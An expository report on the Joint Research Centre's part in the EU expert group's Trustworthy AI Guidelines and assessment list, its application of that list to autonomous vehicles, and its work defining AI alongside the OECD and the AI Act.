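# The Joint Research Centre's Work with the EU Expert Group on AI and with the OECD

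## The JRC's part in drafting the ethics guidelines and the assessment list

The Joint Research Centre (JRC) is the European Commission's in-house science service. It supplies the Commission's policy departments with evidence, and its reports carry a standing notice that their findings do not commit the Commission to any policy. By 2018 its scientists were already using AI in many areas. In *Artificial Intelligence at the JRC*, Anderberg, Asturiol and colleagues describe projects on customs fraud, satellite crop monitoring, drought forecasting and password strength, all presented at an internal workshop in Ispra, Italy, on 23 May 2018. One project at the workshop, HUMAINT ("human behaviour and machine intelligence"), studied how algorithms affect people's thinking, their social and emotional development, and their decisions. Emilia Gómez presented it for a team of five.

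In June 2018 the Commission appointed 52 outside experts to the High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence (AI HLEG) to advise on its AI strategy. DG CNECT, the Commission department for digital policy, ran the group's secretariat. Nathalie Smuha, a lawyer who coordinated the group for DG CNECT, writes in *The EU Approach to Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2019) that its members came from 28 countries, and from universities, companies, trade unions and consumer organisations. The European Commission credits the group with four texts before its mandate ended in July 2020. The Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI (April 2019) set out the qualities an AI system should have to deserve trust. The Assessment List for Trustworthy AI, or ALTAI (July 2020), turned the guidelines into a checklist that organisations can work through themselves. The other two texts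 were a set of policy and investment recommendations and a follow-up on applying them in particular sectors. None of the four was binding, and the Commission is free to ignore the advice of its expert groups, of which it has around 700.

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) is an intergovernmental body, with 36 member countries at the time, that compares national policies and agrees common standards. It was drafting its own AI principles at the same time and published them in May 2019, a month after the Guidelines. Forty-two countries adopted them. Smuha attributes the heavy overlap between the two texts to shared membership, since several AI HLEG experts and the Commission also sat in the OECD's expert group. The OECD also took over the phrase "trustworthy AI", but its principles are more abstract than the Guidelines and have no checklist.

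Both the Guidelines and ALTAI rest on seven requirements. The AI HLEG derived them from four ethical principles (respect for human autonomy, prevention of harm, fairness and explicability), which it took in turn from EU and international human rights law. In the European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019) they run roughly as follows:

1. Human agency and oversight: people can make informed decisions, and someone supervises the system.
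2. Technical robustness and safety: the system is secure, accurate and reliable, with a fallback plan for when something goes wrong.
3. Privacy and data governance: whoever runs the system protects personal data and controls their quality and who may see them.
4. Transparency: people know that they are dealing with an AI system and can get an explanation of its decisions.
5. Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness: the system avoids unfair bias and works for people with disabilities.
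6. Societal and environmental well-being: the system benefits people, future generations included, and spares the environment.
7. Accountability: auditors can examine the system, and people whom it harms can obtain redress.

### Who held the pen

The group first met in Brussels on 27 June 2018. The attendance list in the European Commission's *Minutes of the 1st Meeting* (2018) includes 44 of the 52 members, 11 observers and 20 people from the Commission, half of them from DG CNECT. Gómez, one of the Commission's 20, attended for the JRC. Karine Perset of the OECD was an observer, as were people from the World Bank, the European Patent Office and the French data protection authority.

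Each of these labels came with different powers. Members wrote and signed the text, but the rules of procedure let any of them refuse to sign and write a dissenting opinion. Observers could attend, and joined the discussion at the group's first workshop, but could not sign the text. Commission staff kept the timetable and organised the meetings. They also explained the mandate, which gave them some influence over content. When members asked questions at the first meeting, the Commission answered that the ethical framework must not be "overambitious or theoretical" and that the group should not spend all its time on defining AI.

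The first ideas for the guidelines came from four breakout groups, which ranked possible themes that same day. They wanted a text that citizens could follow, perhaps with a single A4 page on how to put it into practice. Members also heard from the European Group on Ethics in Science and New Technologies, a separate advisory body of academics, which had recently issued a statement on AI and robotics. Smuha calls that statement the expert group's first theoretical input.

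The expert group held a workshop on 20 September 2018 that also included experts from its reserve list, a few ad hoc guests and Commission officials, according to the European Commission's *Outcomes of the AI HLEG Workshop of 20 September 2018* (2018). The working title was then "Trusted AI". Some experts preferred "trustworthy" because they thought developers have to earn trust by showing good results, and the group adopted their word. Participants argued fiercely about autonomous weapons, and some wanted to leave the subject to a specialist working group. The published summary draws on reports by the volunteers who moderated each session and on notes taken by Commission officials.

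The clearest evidence of who did the writing is the European Commission's *AI HLEG Meeting* (2018), the slides for 8 November. They divide the work among twelve subgroups, including "Core Values & Principles", "Red Lines" and "Checklist based on Use Cases". Every member was to join the core writing teams of two subgroups and could follow others passively. The organisers asked for more written contributions, so they were evidently short of text. Smuha's task was to put members in touch with the rapporteur of the subgroup they had picked.

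### From draft to final text

The High-Level Expert Group on AI published its *Draft Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* on 18 December 2018 as a working document for consultation. Anyone could comment through an online form for six weeks, and more than 500 did. Representatives of the member states gave their views at a meeting on 22 January 2019.

Some of the comments changed the text substantially. Many readers thought the draft blurred the line between law and ethics, so the group set up a small legal task force to review it. The draft had given trustworthy AI two components, one of which combined fundamental rights, regulation and ethical principles. The final version has three, requiring trustworthy AI to be lawful, ethical and robust. Readers also asked what to do when two requirements conflict. The group added a section on trade-offs, under which a system should not go ahead in its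 current form if no ethically acceptable trade-off exists. Commenters thought the aim of trustworthy AI "made in Europe" was too narrow, since systems built elsewhere can harm Europeans too.

Other comments only repeated arguments the group was already having. The worst was over whether the Guidelines should treat artificial general intelligence (machines that could learn any intellectual task a human can) as a risk. Members argued about this until the last hour of their last meeting before adoption.

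They met nine times in person over those nine months. The rules called for consensus, with a vote only if consensus failed. All the members signed and nobody filed a dissent, although the first page carries a notice that members do not necessarily agree with every statement in the text. The group published the Guidelines on 8 April 2019. On the same day the Commission adopted a Communication, a formal policy statement, that supported the seven requirements and encouraged developers and users of AI to apply them.

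### The charge of ethics washing

Thomas Metzinger, a German philosopher and one of the group's 52 members, attacked the Guidelines in the newspaper *Der Tagesspiegel* on the day they appeared. He called them "ethics washing", a term for adopting ethical principles in order to put off binding law. He objected to the make-up of the group, which by his count included four ethicists. He also objected to the softening of the red lines, the uses of AI that Europe should rule out. He had worked on these red lines, which covered lethal autonomous weapons and the scoring of citizens by the state. The published Guidelines list autonomous weapons under the milder heading of "critical concerns".

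Smuha answers this charge, though she does not mention Metzinger. She points out that the Commission had asked for non-binding guidelines and that expert groups have no power to make binding ones, so a critic of voluntary rules should complain to the Commission. The same experts then went further in their policy recommendations of June 2019, asking the EU to explore binding rules for the critical concerns and to consider compulsory traceability, auditing and prior oversight for AI systems that significantly affect people's lives.

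Smuha argues that the group was meant to be mixed. Philosophers alone can write a list of principles, but practical instructions also need engineers, lawyers, consumer advocates and the companies that are supposed to follow them. An open consultation brings in people whom no panel can represent. Because the group worked by consensus, industry could not push a text through against the other members. She adds that members often did not divide by interest group on the most disputed questions.

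Smuha's reply works well against the claim that the Guidelines were a substitute for law, because legislation did follow, and the Council of the EU approved the AI Act in May 2024. Her reply is weaker on the red lines. A consensus rule stops any camp from imposing its wording, but it also lets any camp block a flat prohibition, so bans would be the first thing to soften. Smuha does not trace what happened to the "Red Lines" subgroup's proposals. She had also run the process she was defending, and Metzinger had signed the Guidelines.

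### Piloting the assessment list

The Guidelines of April 2019 already contained an assessment list, but the group was uneasy about it. Members had planned to test the questions on real cases before releasing them, but could not do so in nine months. They proposed publishing the list as a pilot version for organisations to try out. The Commission agreed, which gave the group another year.

The pilot ran from 26 June to 1 December 2019. Organisations could fill in a questionnaire, give an in-depth interview or share their experience on the European AI Alliance, the Commission's online forum for people interested in AI policy. By early October, more than 100 questionnaires had come in and 50 interviews were planned, according to the European Commission's *News from the AI HLEG* (2019). DataEthics.eu's *New Assessment List for Trustworthy AI* reports that interviews with selected companies took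 place, and mentions two separate questionnaires for technical and non-technical respondents. Gry Hasselbalch, a co-founder of this Danish think tank, was a member of the expert group.

The group presented the revised list on 17 July 2020. The European Commission's *Assessment List for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence (ALTAI)* (2020) reports that over 350 participants took part in the pilot. That figure includes everyone who took part in some way, so it gives little indication of how many had worked through the whole list on a real system. ALTAI is voluntary, and an organisation can pick the questions that fit its system and add its own.

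ALTAI also exists as an interactive website. University College Cork credits the prototype to its Insight Centre for Data Analytics, where Barry O'Sullivan, one of the expert group's two vice-chairs, led the work. The Commission promotes the tool, but its own scientists did not build it.

### Evidence of JRC input

A body like the JRC could have helped the group by attending, commenting, supplying evidence or drafting, in order from least to most significant. The occasions on which it might have helped are ranked below on that scale.

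| Date | Occasion | Grade for the JRC |
|---|---|---|
| 23 May 2018 | HUMAINT presented at the JRC's first AI workshop | None; the group had not yet met |
| 27 June 2018 | Gómez at the group's first meeting | Attendance |
| 20 September 2018 | Unnamed Commission officials at the workshop | Unknown; attendance or comment at most |
| 8 November 2018 | Commission talks on EU action on AI, speakers unnamed | Unknown; evidence supplied at most |
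| From 18 December 2018 | Open consultation on the draft | Unknown; comment at most |
| 5 July 2019 | JRC's second AI workshop, where teams cited the Guidelines | None; they were using the finished text |

Only the entry for 27 June 2018 is firm, and it is unclear whether Gómez spoke at that meeting. The European Commission's minutes record remarks or presentations by four officials, three from DG CNECT and one from the cabinet of Commissioner Mariya Gabriel. Gómez is not among them, so she probably gave no formal presentation. But she could have contributed to the questions or the breakout discussions, which the minutes report without names. The same is true of Perset. The attendance list for that meeting does not show who came to the eight that followed.

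JRC staff may also have submitted comments to the consultation that outsiders could not trace to them, because commenters could stay anonymous or keep their feedback unpublished.

If the JRC supplied evidence for the guidelines, HUMAINT is the most likely source, but the evidence for this link is weak. The European Commission's timeline of the JRC's work on AI says the project was meant to provide scientific ground for EU policy, "especially in relation to fairness, diversity and transparency". All three words appear in the titles of the seven requirements, and Gómez was present on the group's first day. But fairness and transparency were common terms in AI ethics by 2018, and the group could have taken them from almost anywhere. Anderberg and colleagues end their workshop report by calling for JRC research on transparency, robustness, accountability, ethics and privacy, which are also very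 close to the later requirements, but they do not mention the AI HLEG. Smuha traces the group's first theoretical material to the European Group on Ethics, not to any JRC study.

There is no public evidence that the JRC drafted any of the Guidelines, and some reason to doubt it. The same timeline attributes the seven requirements to the expert group. It credits the JRC with an "instrumental role" in informing the terminology and risk classification of the AI Act, so one would expect it to mention any part of the Guidelines that JRC staff had written. CSER, a Cambridge centre for the study of existential risk, did publicise its help. On the day of publication, its *EU ethics guidelines published* credited two of its researchers, Haydn Belfield and Shahar Avin, with having "contributed advice" to the group. JRC staff may still have helped informally, since a scientist there could answer a colleague's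 question at DG CNECT without leaving any public trace.

The JRC probably had a formal say in the Commission Communication of 8 April 2019 that welcomed the Guidelines, though not in the Guidelines themselves. A Communication needs the agreement of every directorate-general, as Smuha explains, and the JRC is one.

The JRC's use of the Guidelines after publication is much easier to trace than its part in drafting them. *Artificial Intelligence at the JRC* (Nativi, Anastasakis and colleagues, 2020) reports on the workshop of July 2019, and two of the teams in the report cite the Guidelines. One wanted standards for judging whether an AI model is fit for use in chemical safety. The other studied how attackers can fool image-recognition systems, for instance with stickers on a stop sign, and listed the Guidelines under the date of the December draft.

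## How JRC researchers applied the assessment list

Anyone who fills in ALTAI has to judge whether a system is robust and whether people can understand its decisions. In January 2020, six months before the expert group released the list, three JRC researchers examined the scientific basis for such judgements. *Robustness and Explainability of Artificial Intelligence* (Hamon, Junklewitz and Sanchez, 2020) reviews machine learning, in which a program learns patterns from data instead of following rules that a programmer wrote. These patterns are correlations, with no strong guarantee that they reflect real causes. A model can fail on unusual inputs, or because an attacker plants bad examples in the training data or alters an image just enough for the model to misread it.

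Hamon and colleagues wanted developers to assess an AI system's effects on society, much as EU data protection law requires them to assess risky uses of personal data. They also wanted standard methods for testing robustness, to establish the conditions under which a model works, given its training data, mathematical type and intended use. They suggested publishing good practice on known weaknesses. For systems that could harm people's fundamental rights, they recommended "explainability by design", which means designing a system from the start so that people can understand its decisions, instead of trying to reconstruct the reasons afterwards.

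These were directions for future work rather than finished tests. In 2020, firms had no standard way to prove that their AI systems were robust, and the three researchers wrote that efficient measures against the risks were still lacking.

### Seventy criteria for a self-driving car

In *Trustworthy Autonomous Vehicles*, Fernández Llorca and Gómez (2021) applied the whole finished list to autonomous vehicles. Gómez had attended the expert group's first meeting for the JRC, and the two did this work within the HUMAINT project. As far as they knew, nobody had translated the seven requirements to such vehicles before.

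The JRC researchers began by rewriting the expert group's four ethical principles for cars. Respect for human autonomy, for instance, meant that a car must not take people where they do not want to go or ignore a request to stop. The researchers then condensed the assessment list, ALTAI, into 70 numbered criteria, of which 22 cover technical robustness and safety and only five cover transparency.

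The researchers described the vehicle itself using the six-level scale of SAE International, an engineering standards body. At Level 2, the car steers and controls its speed while the driver supervises. At Level 3, the car drives itself, but the driver must take over on request. At Level 4, nobody has to take over within the conditions the car was designed for. Level 5 has no such limits, and the researchers doubted that a car like that would ever exist.

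An autonomous car has five technical layers, and AI plays a large part in each:

- Localisation finds the car's position on a detailed map, to within a few centimetres.
- Scene understanding detects other road users and predicts where they will go.
- Path planning chooses a route through the traffic.
- Control turns that route into steering and speed.
- User interaction covers communication with passengers and with people outside.

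Fernández Llorca and Gómez assessed the vehicle as a whole rather than each layer separately. They thought this was more feasible and the best way to cover every criterion, but admitted that it was less thorough. A car with excellent braking control and poor pedestrian detection would get a single verdict, though an engineer would need separate verdicts on braking and detection.

They rated each criterion as critical in the short term, important in the medium term, or likely to have an impact in the long term. These ratings express relevance and urgency, and are based on the researchers' own qualitative reading of the literature, so they oversell the method when they describe it in their summary as quantifying maturity, relevance and time horizon. They discuss maturity separately under each requirement. For example, interfaces for people inside the car were a well-known research topic, while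 interfaces for pedestrians were much less mature. Design for passengers with disabilities had hardly got beyond concepts.

The researchers rated the maturity of the driving technology as of 2021 on a nine-point scale, where 9 means proven in real operation. Level 2 systems scored 9, Level 4 systems 4 to 7, and Level 5 systems 1 to 4.

### Human agency and oversight in a driverless taxi

Suppose a company wants to run Level 4 taxis and is working through the assessment list, starting with the first requirement, human agency and oversight. It could answer most of the questions under that requirement from Fernández Llorca and Gómez's findings on passengers at Levels 4 and 5, although they do not assess a particular taxi.

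One ALTAI question is what kind of human oversight the system has. A human "in the loop" gives commands before the system continues, and a human "on the loop" monitors it and can step in. A passenger in a self-driving taxi is out of the loop. The company could point to control-centre staff who each supervise several cars, but it would have to show what those staff can see and how fast they can act. Pedestrians have more power over the taxi than its passenger does, because the car brakes if one of them steps into the road. Fernández Llorca and Gómez count this as being on the loop. Pedestrians can also abuse this power, since those who know the car will always stop can walk out in front of it whenever they like.

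The next question is whether the car has a stop button. Here the company can provide real evidence by fitting a button or a voice command and demonstrating that the car pulls over. But in 2021 there was no clear protocol for what passengers at Levels 4 and 5 may control, or how, and there were no adequate tests of whether a car that ends a trip early stops somewhere safe.

Other questions concern people's autonomy, which depends partly on their sense of agency, the feeling of controlling one's actions and their consequences. Several experiments have found that this feeling weakens as automation increases. People who want more control over the driving are also less willing to use autonomous cars. The company could survey its passengers, which is the usual method, but people can feel in control when they are not. Fernández Llorca and Gómez mention placebo buttons at pedestrian crossings, which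 discourage people from crossing at the wrong moment by giving them a sense of agency. A placebo button in a taxi might similarly improve survey results without giving passengers any control. There are also laboratory measures, but one produces noisy results and another does not suit continuous activities such as a taxi ride.

ALTAI also has a question about training people to exercise oversight. Airline pilots train at length on automation, and Fernández Llorca and Gómez think some minimum training is reasonable for drivers of partly automated cars. Passengers won't take a course before riding in an automated taxi, so they have to learn from the car's displays, which could show the planned route, the obstacles the car has detected and its confidence level.

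The company would therefore have a good answer to the question about the stop button but weak answers to most of the others. It could not rely on official safety tests either, because they had no adequate scenarios for human agency and oversight.

### Emergency braking and the missing questions

A Swedish team outside the JRC got a rather different result from the same list. In *Exploring the Assessment List for Trustworthy AI*, Borg, Bronson and colleagues (2021) applied it to SMIRK, a research prototype that brakes for pedestrians at Level 2 driving automation. When a radar detects something that the car would hit in under four seconds, a neural network checks a camera image for a pedestrian, and the car brakes if the network detects one. Another component rejects images too unlike the training data and alerts the driver to take over.

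The team imagined a supplier, "Company X", that would sell SMIRK to a car maker. Two students drafted the assessment, two researchers refined it with ethics in mind, and four engineers from industry checked it. The team found most of ALTAI applicable but judged some parts unnecessary, especially those on human agency and transparency.

| Requirement | Main gaps for autonomous vehicles (Fernández Llorca and Gómez) | Verdict for SMIRK (Borg and colleagues) |
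|---|---|---|
| Human agency and oversight | No clear way for passengers to exercise control | Mostly applies; drop questions on social interaction and on mistaking the AI for a person |
| Technical robustness and safety | No overall measure of accuracy; fallback plans need new tests | All applies; safety and security certificates would largely cover it |
| Privacy and data governance | Anonymised images must keep the details that help predict movement | All applies, except to a first version trained only on synthetic images |
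| Transparency | Machine-learning components are hard to trace | Traceability and explanation apply; informing users is the car maker's job |
| Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness | Too little research on bias in detecting pedestrians | Bias applies; accessibility is the car maker's job |
| Societal and environmental well-being | Effect on emissions unknown; job losses likely at Levels 4 and 5 | None of it applies |
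| Accountability | Independent auditors are essential, but few have the expertise | Applies, except redress, because the driver remains responsible |

Much of the difference comes from whether a human is driving. Borg and colleagues considered braking for no reason a greater hazard than missing a pedestrian, because a human can still brake when SMIRK does not. That reasoning does not apply to a driverless taxi. Fernández Llorca and Gómez give the driver full responsibility at Level 2 and none at Levels 4 and 5, so a brake supplier can skip a question about redress that is one of the hardest for a taxi company.

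The rest is mostly due to the supplier's place in the supply chain. SMIRK does not communicate with the driver directly, because the car maker combines signals from dozens of such systems into one dashboard. The questions about informing users and about accessibility still need an answer, but from the car maker instead of the supplier. If every supplier passes these questions on, someone has to check that the car maker answers them.

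Neither explanation fully covers the environment. Borg and colleagues set aside the whole sixth requirement because, they argued, driver assistance has only a marginal and indirect effect on society. But one planned version of SMIRK would retrain its network every night in every car, which would use electricity whatever the level of automation. The effect may be small, but a supplier could at least estimate it.

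Borg and colleagues asked for three changes to ALTAI. They wanted separate versions for the design, development and operation of a system, a clearer structure with less repetition, and versions for particular industries, written by groups of ethicists and engineers. The JRC's vehicle study is a partial step towards a version for cars, but it surveys research problems and is not a form that a manufacturer could fill in. Neither study assessed a product on sale. Company X is fictional, and so are its data protection officer and fairness training.

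### A checklist with no pass mark

An obvious objection to ALTAI is that it sets no pass mark and leaves firms to judge themselves. Critics cited in *E-LENS* (2025) add that it does not measure how far an organisation's work on AI ethics has come, and that it lacks practical recommendations. Borg and colleagues had this problem with fairness, because the list requires firms to define it but suggests no definition.

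Recent medical uses support the objection. In *Trustworthy Data-driven Chronological Age Estimation from Panoramic Dental Images* (2026), the developers of AgeX, a tool that estimates age from pictures of teeth, scored their own system on all seven requirements. Human agency and oversight scored lowest, at 3.66. In response, they added a disclaimer affirming their respect for human autonomy, which gives users no more control than before. Societal and environmental well-being scored second lowest, at 3.75, and they recommended continuing to check the environmental impact. They decided that the other five requirements needed no changes.

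In the X-ray project in *Towards an Evaluation Framework for Explainable Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2025), a trust survey revealed a problem that the ALTAI check had not revealed. The project's designers showed specialists an AI's prediction together with an explanation of it. They considered the interface fully consistent with ALTAI's requirement on human agency and oversight, because it made clear that AI was in use. When they then surveyed the specialists, they found that the specialists did not fully trust the system, and they concluded that it was unfit for real-world use.

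Defenders can reply that ALTAI was only meant to raise questions. *Assessment List for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*, an entry in the OECD's online catalogue of tools for trustworthy AI, describes the list as a flexible aid that makes organisations aware of risks and shows them where they still need safeguards. The entry is written in the first person plural, evidently by the list's makers. The OECD does not vet the tools in its catalogue, and this entry has no use cases. But *Developing Competency in AI Ethics* (2026), a training framework, does use the list in this spirit. It follows the ALTAI requirements and sorts the measures for meeting them into technical ones, organisational ones and those that are both.

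A better reply is that nobody can set a pass mark without something to measure. In March 2022, JRC researchers from three units, including those behind both earlier studies, held a workshop on testing automated vehicles. *Toward explainable, robust and fair AI in automated and autonomous vehicles* (Kriston, Hamon and colleagues, 2023) reports that nobody had a scientifically sound way to audit the decisions an AI makes while driving. Testers treated the car as a black box and tried it in a limited set of traffic situations. Situations that are hard for a human driver may also be the wrong ones for testing an AI, which can fail in quite different situations.

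McCormack and Bendechache (2024) reviewed 63 publications for *A Comprehensive Survey and Classification of Evaluation Criteria for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* and found that fairness is the requirement with the most developed metrics. Even so, Kriston and colleagues found too little data to judge whether automated vehicles treat people fairly. The standard test dummies did not represent different social groups.

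So the objection matters little if ALTAI is used to prepare for an assessment, but it does matter if ALTAI is cited as proof of trustworthiness. Borg and colleagues conclude that an "ALTAI-compliant" SMIRK is possible, but without a pass mark it is hard to say what compliance would mean.

### From voluntary questions to legal duties

The AI Act made part of this binding. Its main duties apply to high-risk systems, which include safety components of regulated products, such as medical devices, and systems for listed purposes, such as border control, education and law enforcement. Providers must show that a system meets Articles 8 to 15 before they put it on the market. They must manage risks, govern their data, write technical documentation, keep logs, inform the organisations that use the system, and provide for human oversight. The system must also be accurate, robust and secure against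 cyberattack.

The Joint Research Centre's *Artificial Intelligence in Autonomous Vehicles* (2022), a policy brief on the vehicle study, says that the draft Act drew on "a subset" of the seven requirements, but Ferrario (2026), in *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity*, writes that the articles implement all seven.

The brief's wording fits the list of duties better. Human oversight, robustness, data governance and transparency have clear counterparts in the list. Accountability is partly covered by the duties on risk management and record-keeping, but no listed duty covers redress. Fairness is covered mainly by the article on data. None of the listed duties concerns the environment or society, so the sixth requirement stayed voluntary for high-risk systems. The Act's preamble discusses all seven requirements, and Recital 165 encourages providers to adopt further requirements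 from the Guidelines voluntarily.

For high-risk systems that are not part of a regulated product, the Act provides for either an internal check by the provider or an assessment by an outside body. Even the internal check requires much more than ALTAI does. The provider must document and justify its performance metrics, monitor the system after sale, and repeat the assessment after any substantial change not planned for in the original.

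The route is less direct for cars because they have their own EU approval rules. In the JRC brief, Fernández Llorca and Gómez expected future versions of those rules to be consistent with the AI Act. They wrote that the rules could cover matters beyond safety and robustness, such as privacy, transparency and fairness. They recommended an in-depth discussion among interested parties to define what a trustworthy autonomous vehicle must do.

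## Defining AI so that it can be measured

The AI Act's rules on high-risk systems apply only to software that counts as an AI system, so regulators need a definition of one. The JRC needed a definition earlier, to monitor AI in Europe. In December 2018 the Commission launched AI Watch, a monitoring service that the JRC developed with DG CNECT. One of its tasks was to follow the Coordinated Plan, a plan for developing AI in the EU that the Commission and the member states had agreed that month. To do that, JRC researchers had to find and count the companies and research organisations that work on AI.

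A one-sentence definition of AI is little help in measuring AI activity. *AI Watch. Defining Artificial Intelligence* (Samoili, López Cobo and colleagues, 2020) found that many definitions compare machines with human intelligence, which is itself hard to define and measure. Most describe an ideal rather than something measurable. Official statistics are little help either, because they classify companies by industry or product, and AI spans many of each. The JRC therefore wrote an operational definition consisting of categories and search terms for identifying AI activity in large collections of documents.

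### From 55 documents to a list of keywords

Samoili and colleagues began by reading 55 documents from 1955 to 2019 that defined AI or divided it into fields. Of these, 29 came from governments and other institutions, 23 from researchers and three from market analysts. Four features recurred: an AI system perceives its environment, processes information, makes decisions (which includes reasoning and learning) and pursues specific goals.

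JRC researchers started from the AI HLEG's 2019 definition because they thought it the most complete, though they admitted it was too technical for some purposes, such as business surveys. Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, started from the shorter definition in the Commission's 2018 AI strategy and planned a survey question that names familiar technologies such as speech recognition.

The next step was a taxonomy of eight domains. Five are core domains, which cover the basic abilities that AI researchers try to give machines: reasoning, planning, learning, communication and perception. The other three, called "transversal" because they cut across the core domains, are integration and interaction (which includes robots and automated vehicles), AI services sold through the cloud, and ethics and philosophy. The taxonomy includes ethics, although it is not a technology, because AI Watch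 also had to monitor AI's effects on society. The domains overlap, since much of computer vision and language processing uses machine learning.

Then the JRC needed search terms for each domain, and drew up the list in five steps:

1. The researchers searched Scopus, a database of scientific publications, for articles from 2005, 2009 and 2017 that mentioned "artificial intelligence" in the title, abstract or keywords. They picked out 137 specialised journals and took everything those journals had published in the three years, 25,600 articles in all. This caught AI papers that never use the phrase. They chose terms from the 300 most frequent keywords of each year.
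2. They extracted common words and short phrases from companies' descriptions of their activities, and checked by hand which were relevant.
3. JRC staff merged synonyms and shortened the list, giving priority to terms that came from both sources.
4. They ran a topic model, a program that groups words that tend to occur in the same documents, on 64,000 descriptions of research and industrial activity. It produced six themes, and they added the most typical words from each.
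5. A panel of experts reviewed the result.

The fourth step was meant to keep the experts' biases out, but it favoured the topics that companies and laboratories worked on most. The six themes were machine learning, computer vision, language processing, automated vehicles, robotics and AI services. Reasoning and ethics were missing, and the JRC added terms for them only after the expert review.

One of the six panel members, Virginia Dignum of Umeå University, also belonged to the AI HLEG. She commented on the JRC's work, but there is no sign that she did so on the group's behalf. The panel was not fully independent. Panel members Henrik Junklewitz and Ignacio Sánchez worked at the JRC and had just co-written its report on robustness. Another member, Ramón López de Mántaras, had coordinated the working group on Spain's AI strategy, whose taxonomy and keywords the JRC had used as material.

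### How a search goes wrong

A company might describe its product as "industrial robots for the classification of apples". Both "industrial robot" and "classification" are among the JRC's search terms, so a plain search would count the company as an AI firm even if its robots only weigh the apples and follow a fixed program.

Samoili and colleagues treat some terms, such as "deep learning" and "face recognition", as enough on their own to identify AI activity. Ambiguous terms, such as "industrial robot", "classification" and "accountability", count only if a core AI term appears with them. This rule excludes an apple company that mentions its industrial robots but no core AI term, which is correct if the robots only weigh fruit. If the robots use a neural network to spot bruises and the company doesn't mention it, the rule misses a real AI firm. No adjustment to the rule can fix both errors,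 because the company's description is identical in the two cases. Any count of AI companies, or of investment in them, therefore depends on whether the researchers preferred to risk including firms that don't use AI or missing firms that do.

The keywords also go out of date. In the learning and communication domains, the 2020 list has "chatbot" and "natural language generation" but not "large language model". A company that described its product only as a large language model would match no terms in either domain. The JRC knew that the field would change and planned to repeat the process.

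The Joint Research Centre (JRC) published a second edition in October 2021, after the Commission had proposed the AI Act. *AI Watch. Defining Artificial Intelligence 2.0* added the proposal's legal definition and extended the collection of definitions to 2021. It also described other ways to sort AI, such as by family of algorithm, by the mental ability it reproduces or by economic sector. The JRC rightly kept its operational definition, because AI Watch has to sort thousands of organisations by what they write about themselves, whereas a regulator can examine how one particular system works.

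### Four definitions and one chatbot

The definitions of the AI HLEG, the OECD and the AI Act are meant for people to interpret. Their differences show up in a case that none of the drafters had in mind in 2019, in which a company trains a language model to predict the next piece of text, adjusts it using people's ratings of its answers, and offers it to the public as a chatbot.

| Definition | Goals | Outputs | Is the chatbot AI? |
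|---|---|---|---|
| AI HLEG, 2019 | "a complex goal" | The "best action(s)" to reach the goal | Yes, if answering a message is a complex goal |
| OECD, 2019 | "human-defined" objectives | Predictions, recommendations or decisions | Probably, on a generous reading of both phrases |
| OECD, November 2023 | "explicit or implicit objectives" | The same, plus "content" | Yes |
| AI Act, 2024 | "explicit or implicit objectives" | The same, plus "content" | Yes |

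The "complex goal" in the definition by the High-Level Expert Group on AI (AI HLEG) fits some conversations better than others. Planning a two-week holiday is a complex goal, but replying to "hello" hardly is. The group's *A definition of AI* (2018), which contains an earlier version of the definition, explains that people give AI systems their goals, but not what makes a goal complex. The rest of the definition is easier to satisfy. The group counted a keyboard as a sensor, so a chatbot that receives a typed message perceives its environment. The 2018 wording required a system to reason on knowledge, but the 2019 wording also accepts "processing the information", so applying it to a language model doesn't require deciding whether the model really reasons.

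The OECD's 2019 definition refers to "human-defined" objectives, which makes it hard to apply to a chatbot. The chatbot's developers chose how to train it, but they did not write down all the objectives it ended up with. When the OECD explained its 2023 revision, it gave ChatGPT as an example of a system with implicit objectives, acquired partly by imitating human text and partly from human feedback. The Commission, however, counts a cost function, the quantity that training tries to minimise, as an explicit objective, and language models have one too. The revised definition covers the chatbot under either interpretation because it includes both explicit and implicit objectives.

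A chatbot's reply is technically a string of predictions, but few people would call a draft email a prediction. Adding "content" to the OECD's list of outputs removes any doubt that such text is covered. The OECD regards content as a subset of the outputs already listed, so the new word clarifies the definition without widening it. JRC researchers came to a similar view of the AI Act. Fernández Llorca, Gómez and colleagues (2024) compared the Commission's, Parliament's and Council's versions of the Act before the final deal, and argued that any definition of an AI system that includes "content" already covers generative AI.

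### Why the EU moved towards the OECD's wording

The OECD adopted its revised definition of AI on 8 November 2023, according to *OECD updates definition of Artificial Intelligence*, which predicted that the EU would adopt it too. The AI Act's definition is almost the same. The main difference is that the Act defines AI systems as ones that "may" adapt after deployment, while the OECD notes that systems vary in how much they adapt.

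The EU likely had two reasons for aligning its definition of AI with the OECD's. Critics had called the definition in the first draft of the AI Act too broad, and Parliament was trying to narrow it, as Deloitte's *Defining AI under the EU AI Act* recounts. Many governments had also agreed on the OECD's text, and a common definition makes it easier for rules in different countries to work together. The EU and the United States adopted the same wording in the EU-U.S. Trade and Technology Council's *EU-U.S. Terminology and Taxonomy for Artificial Intelligence*, a glossary that also draws on the JRC for its definition of machine learning.

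The EU and the OECD each adjusted to the other in defining AI. The OECD revised its definition before finishing the review of its AI principles, partly to align it with rules being written in the EU and Japan. Digital Watch's *OECD's updated AI definition paves the way for EU's comprehensive AI regulation* reports that the OECD's Council endorsed the revision. The Commission sits on that Council alongside the member countries' ambassadors, according to the OECD's *Guidelines for ONE AI members* (2024).

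### What the Commission's guidelines add

The Act's definition took effect on 2 February 2025. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025), in their final version of 29 July, break it down into seven elements. A system need not be able to adapt after deployment, but it must be able to infer how to produce its outputs, either by learning from data or by reasoning from knowledge that experts have encoded. Software that only carries out rules written by people does not qualify.

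The Commission also gives examples of software that falls outside the definition:

- machine learning that merely speeds up an established calculation, such as a physics-based weather simulation
- ordinary spreadsheets and databases
- a chess program that searches through moves using a hand-written scoring formula
- a forecast that uses last week's average temperature to predict tomorrow's.

The chatbot is easy to classify, since the Commission mentions GPT technology under "content". The guidelines distinguish a system's objectives from its intended purpose. A company's virtual assistant may have the objective of answering questions about a set of documents accurately, while its intended purpose is to help a particular department with its work. The underlying language model may fall under separate rules for general-purpose models, which the guidelines do not cover.

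Older kinds of software are harder to classify. The Commission's guidelines list search and optimisation among AI techniques but exclude a chess program that works by searching. They also suggest that long-established use may indicate that software does only basic data processing. That is a strange test, because a program's age has little to do with how it works. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle such cases.

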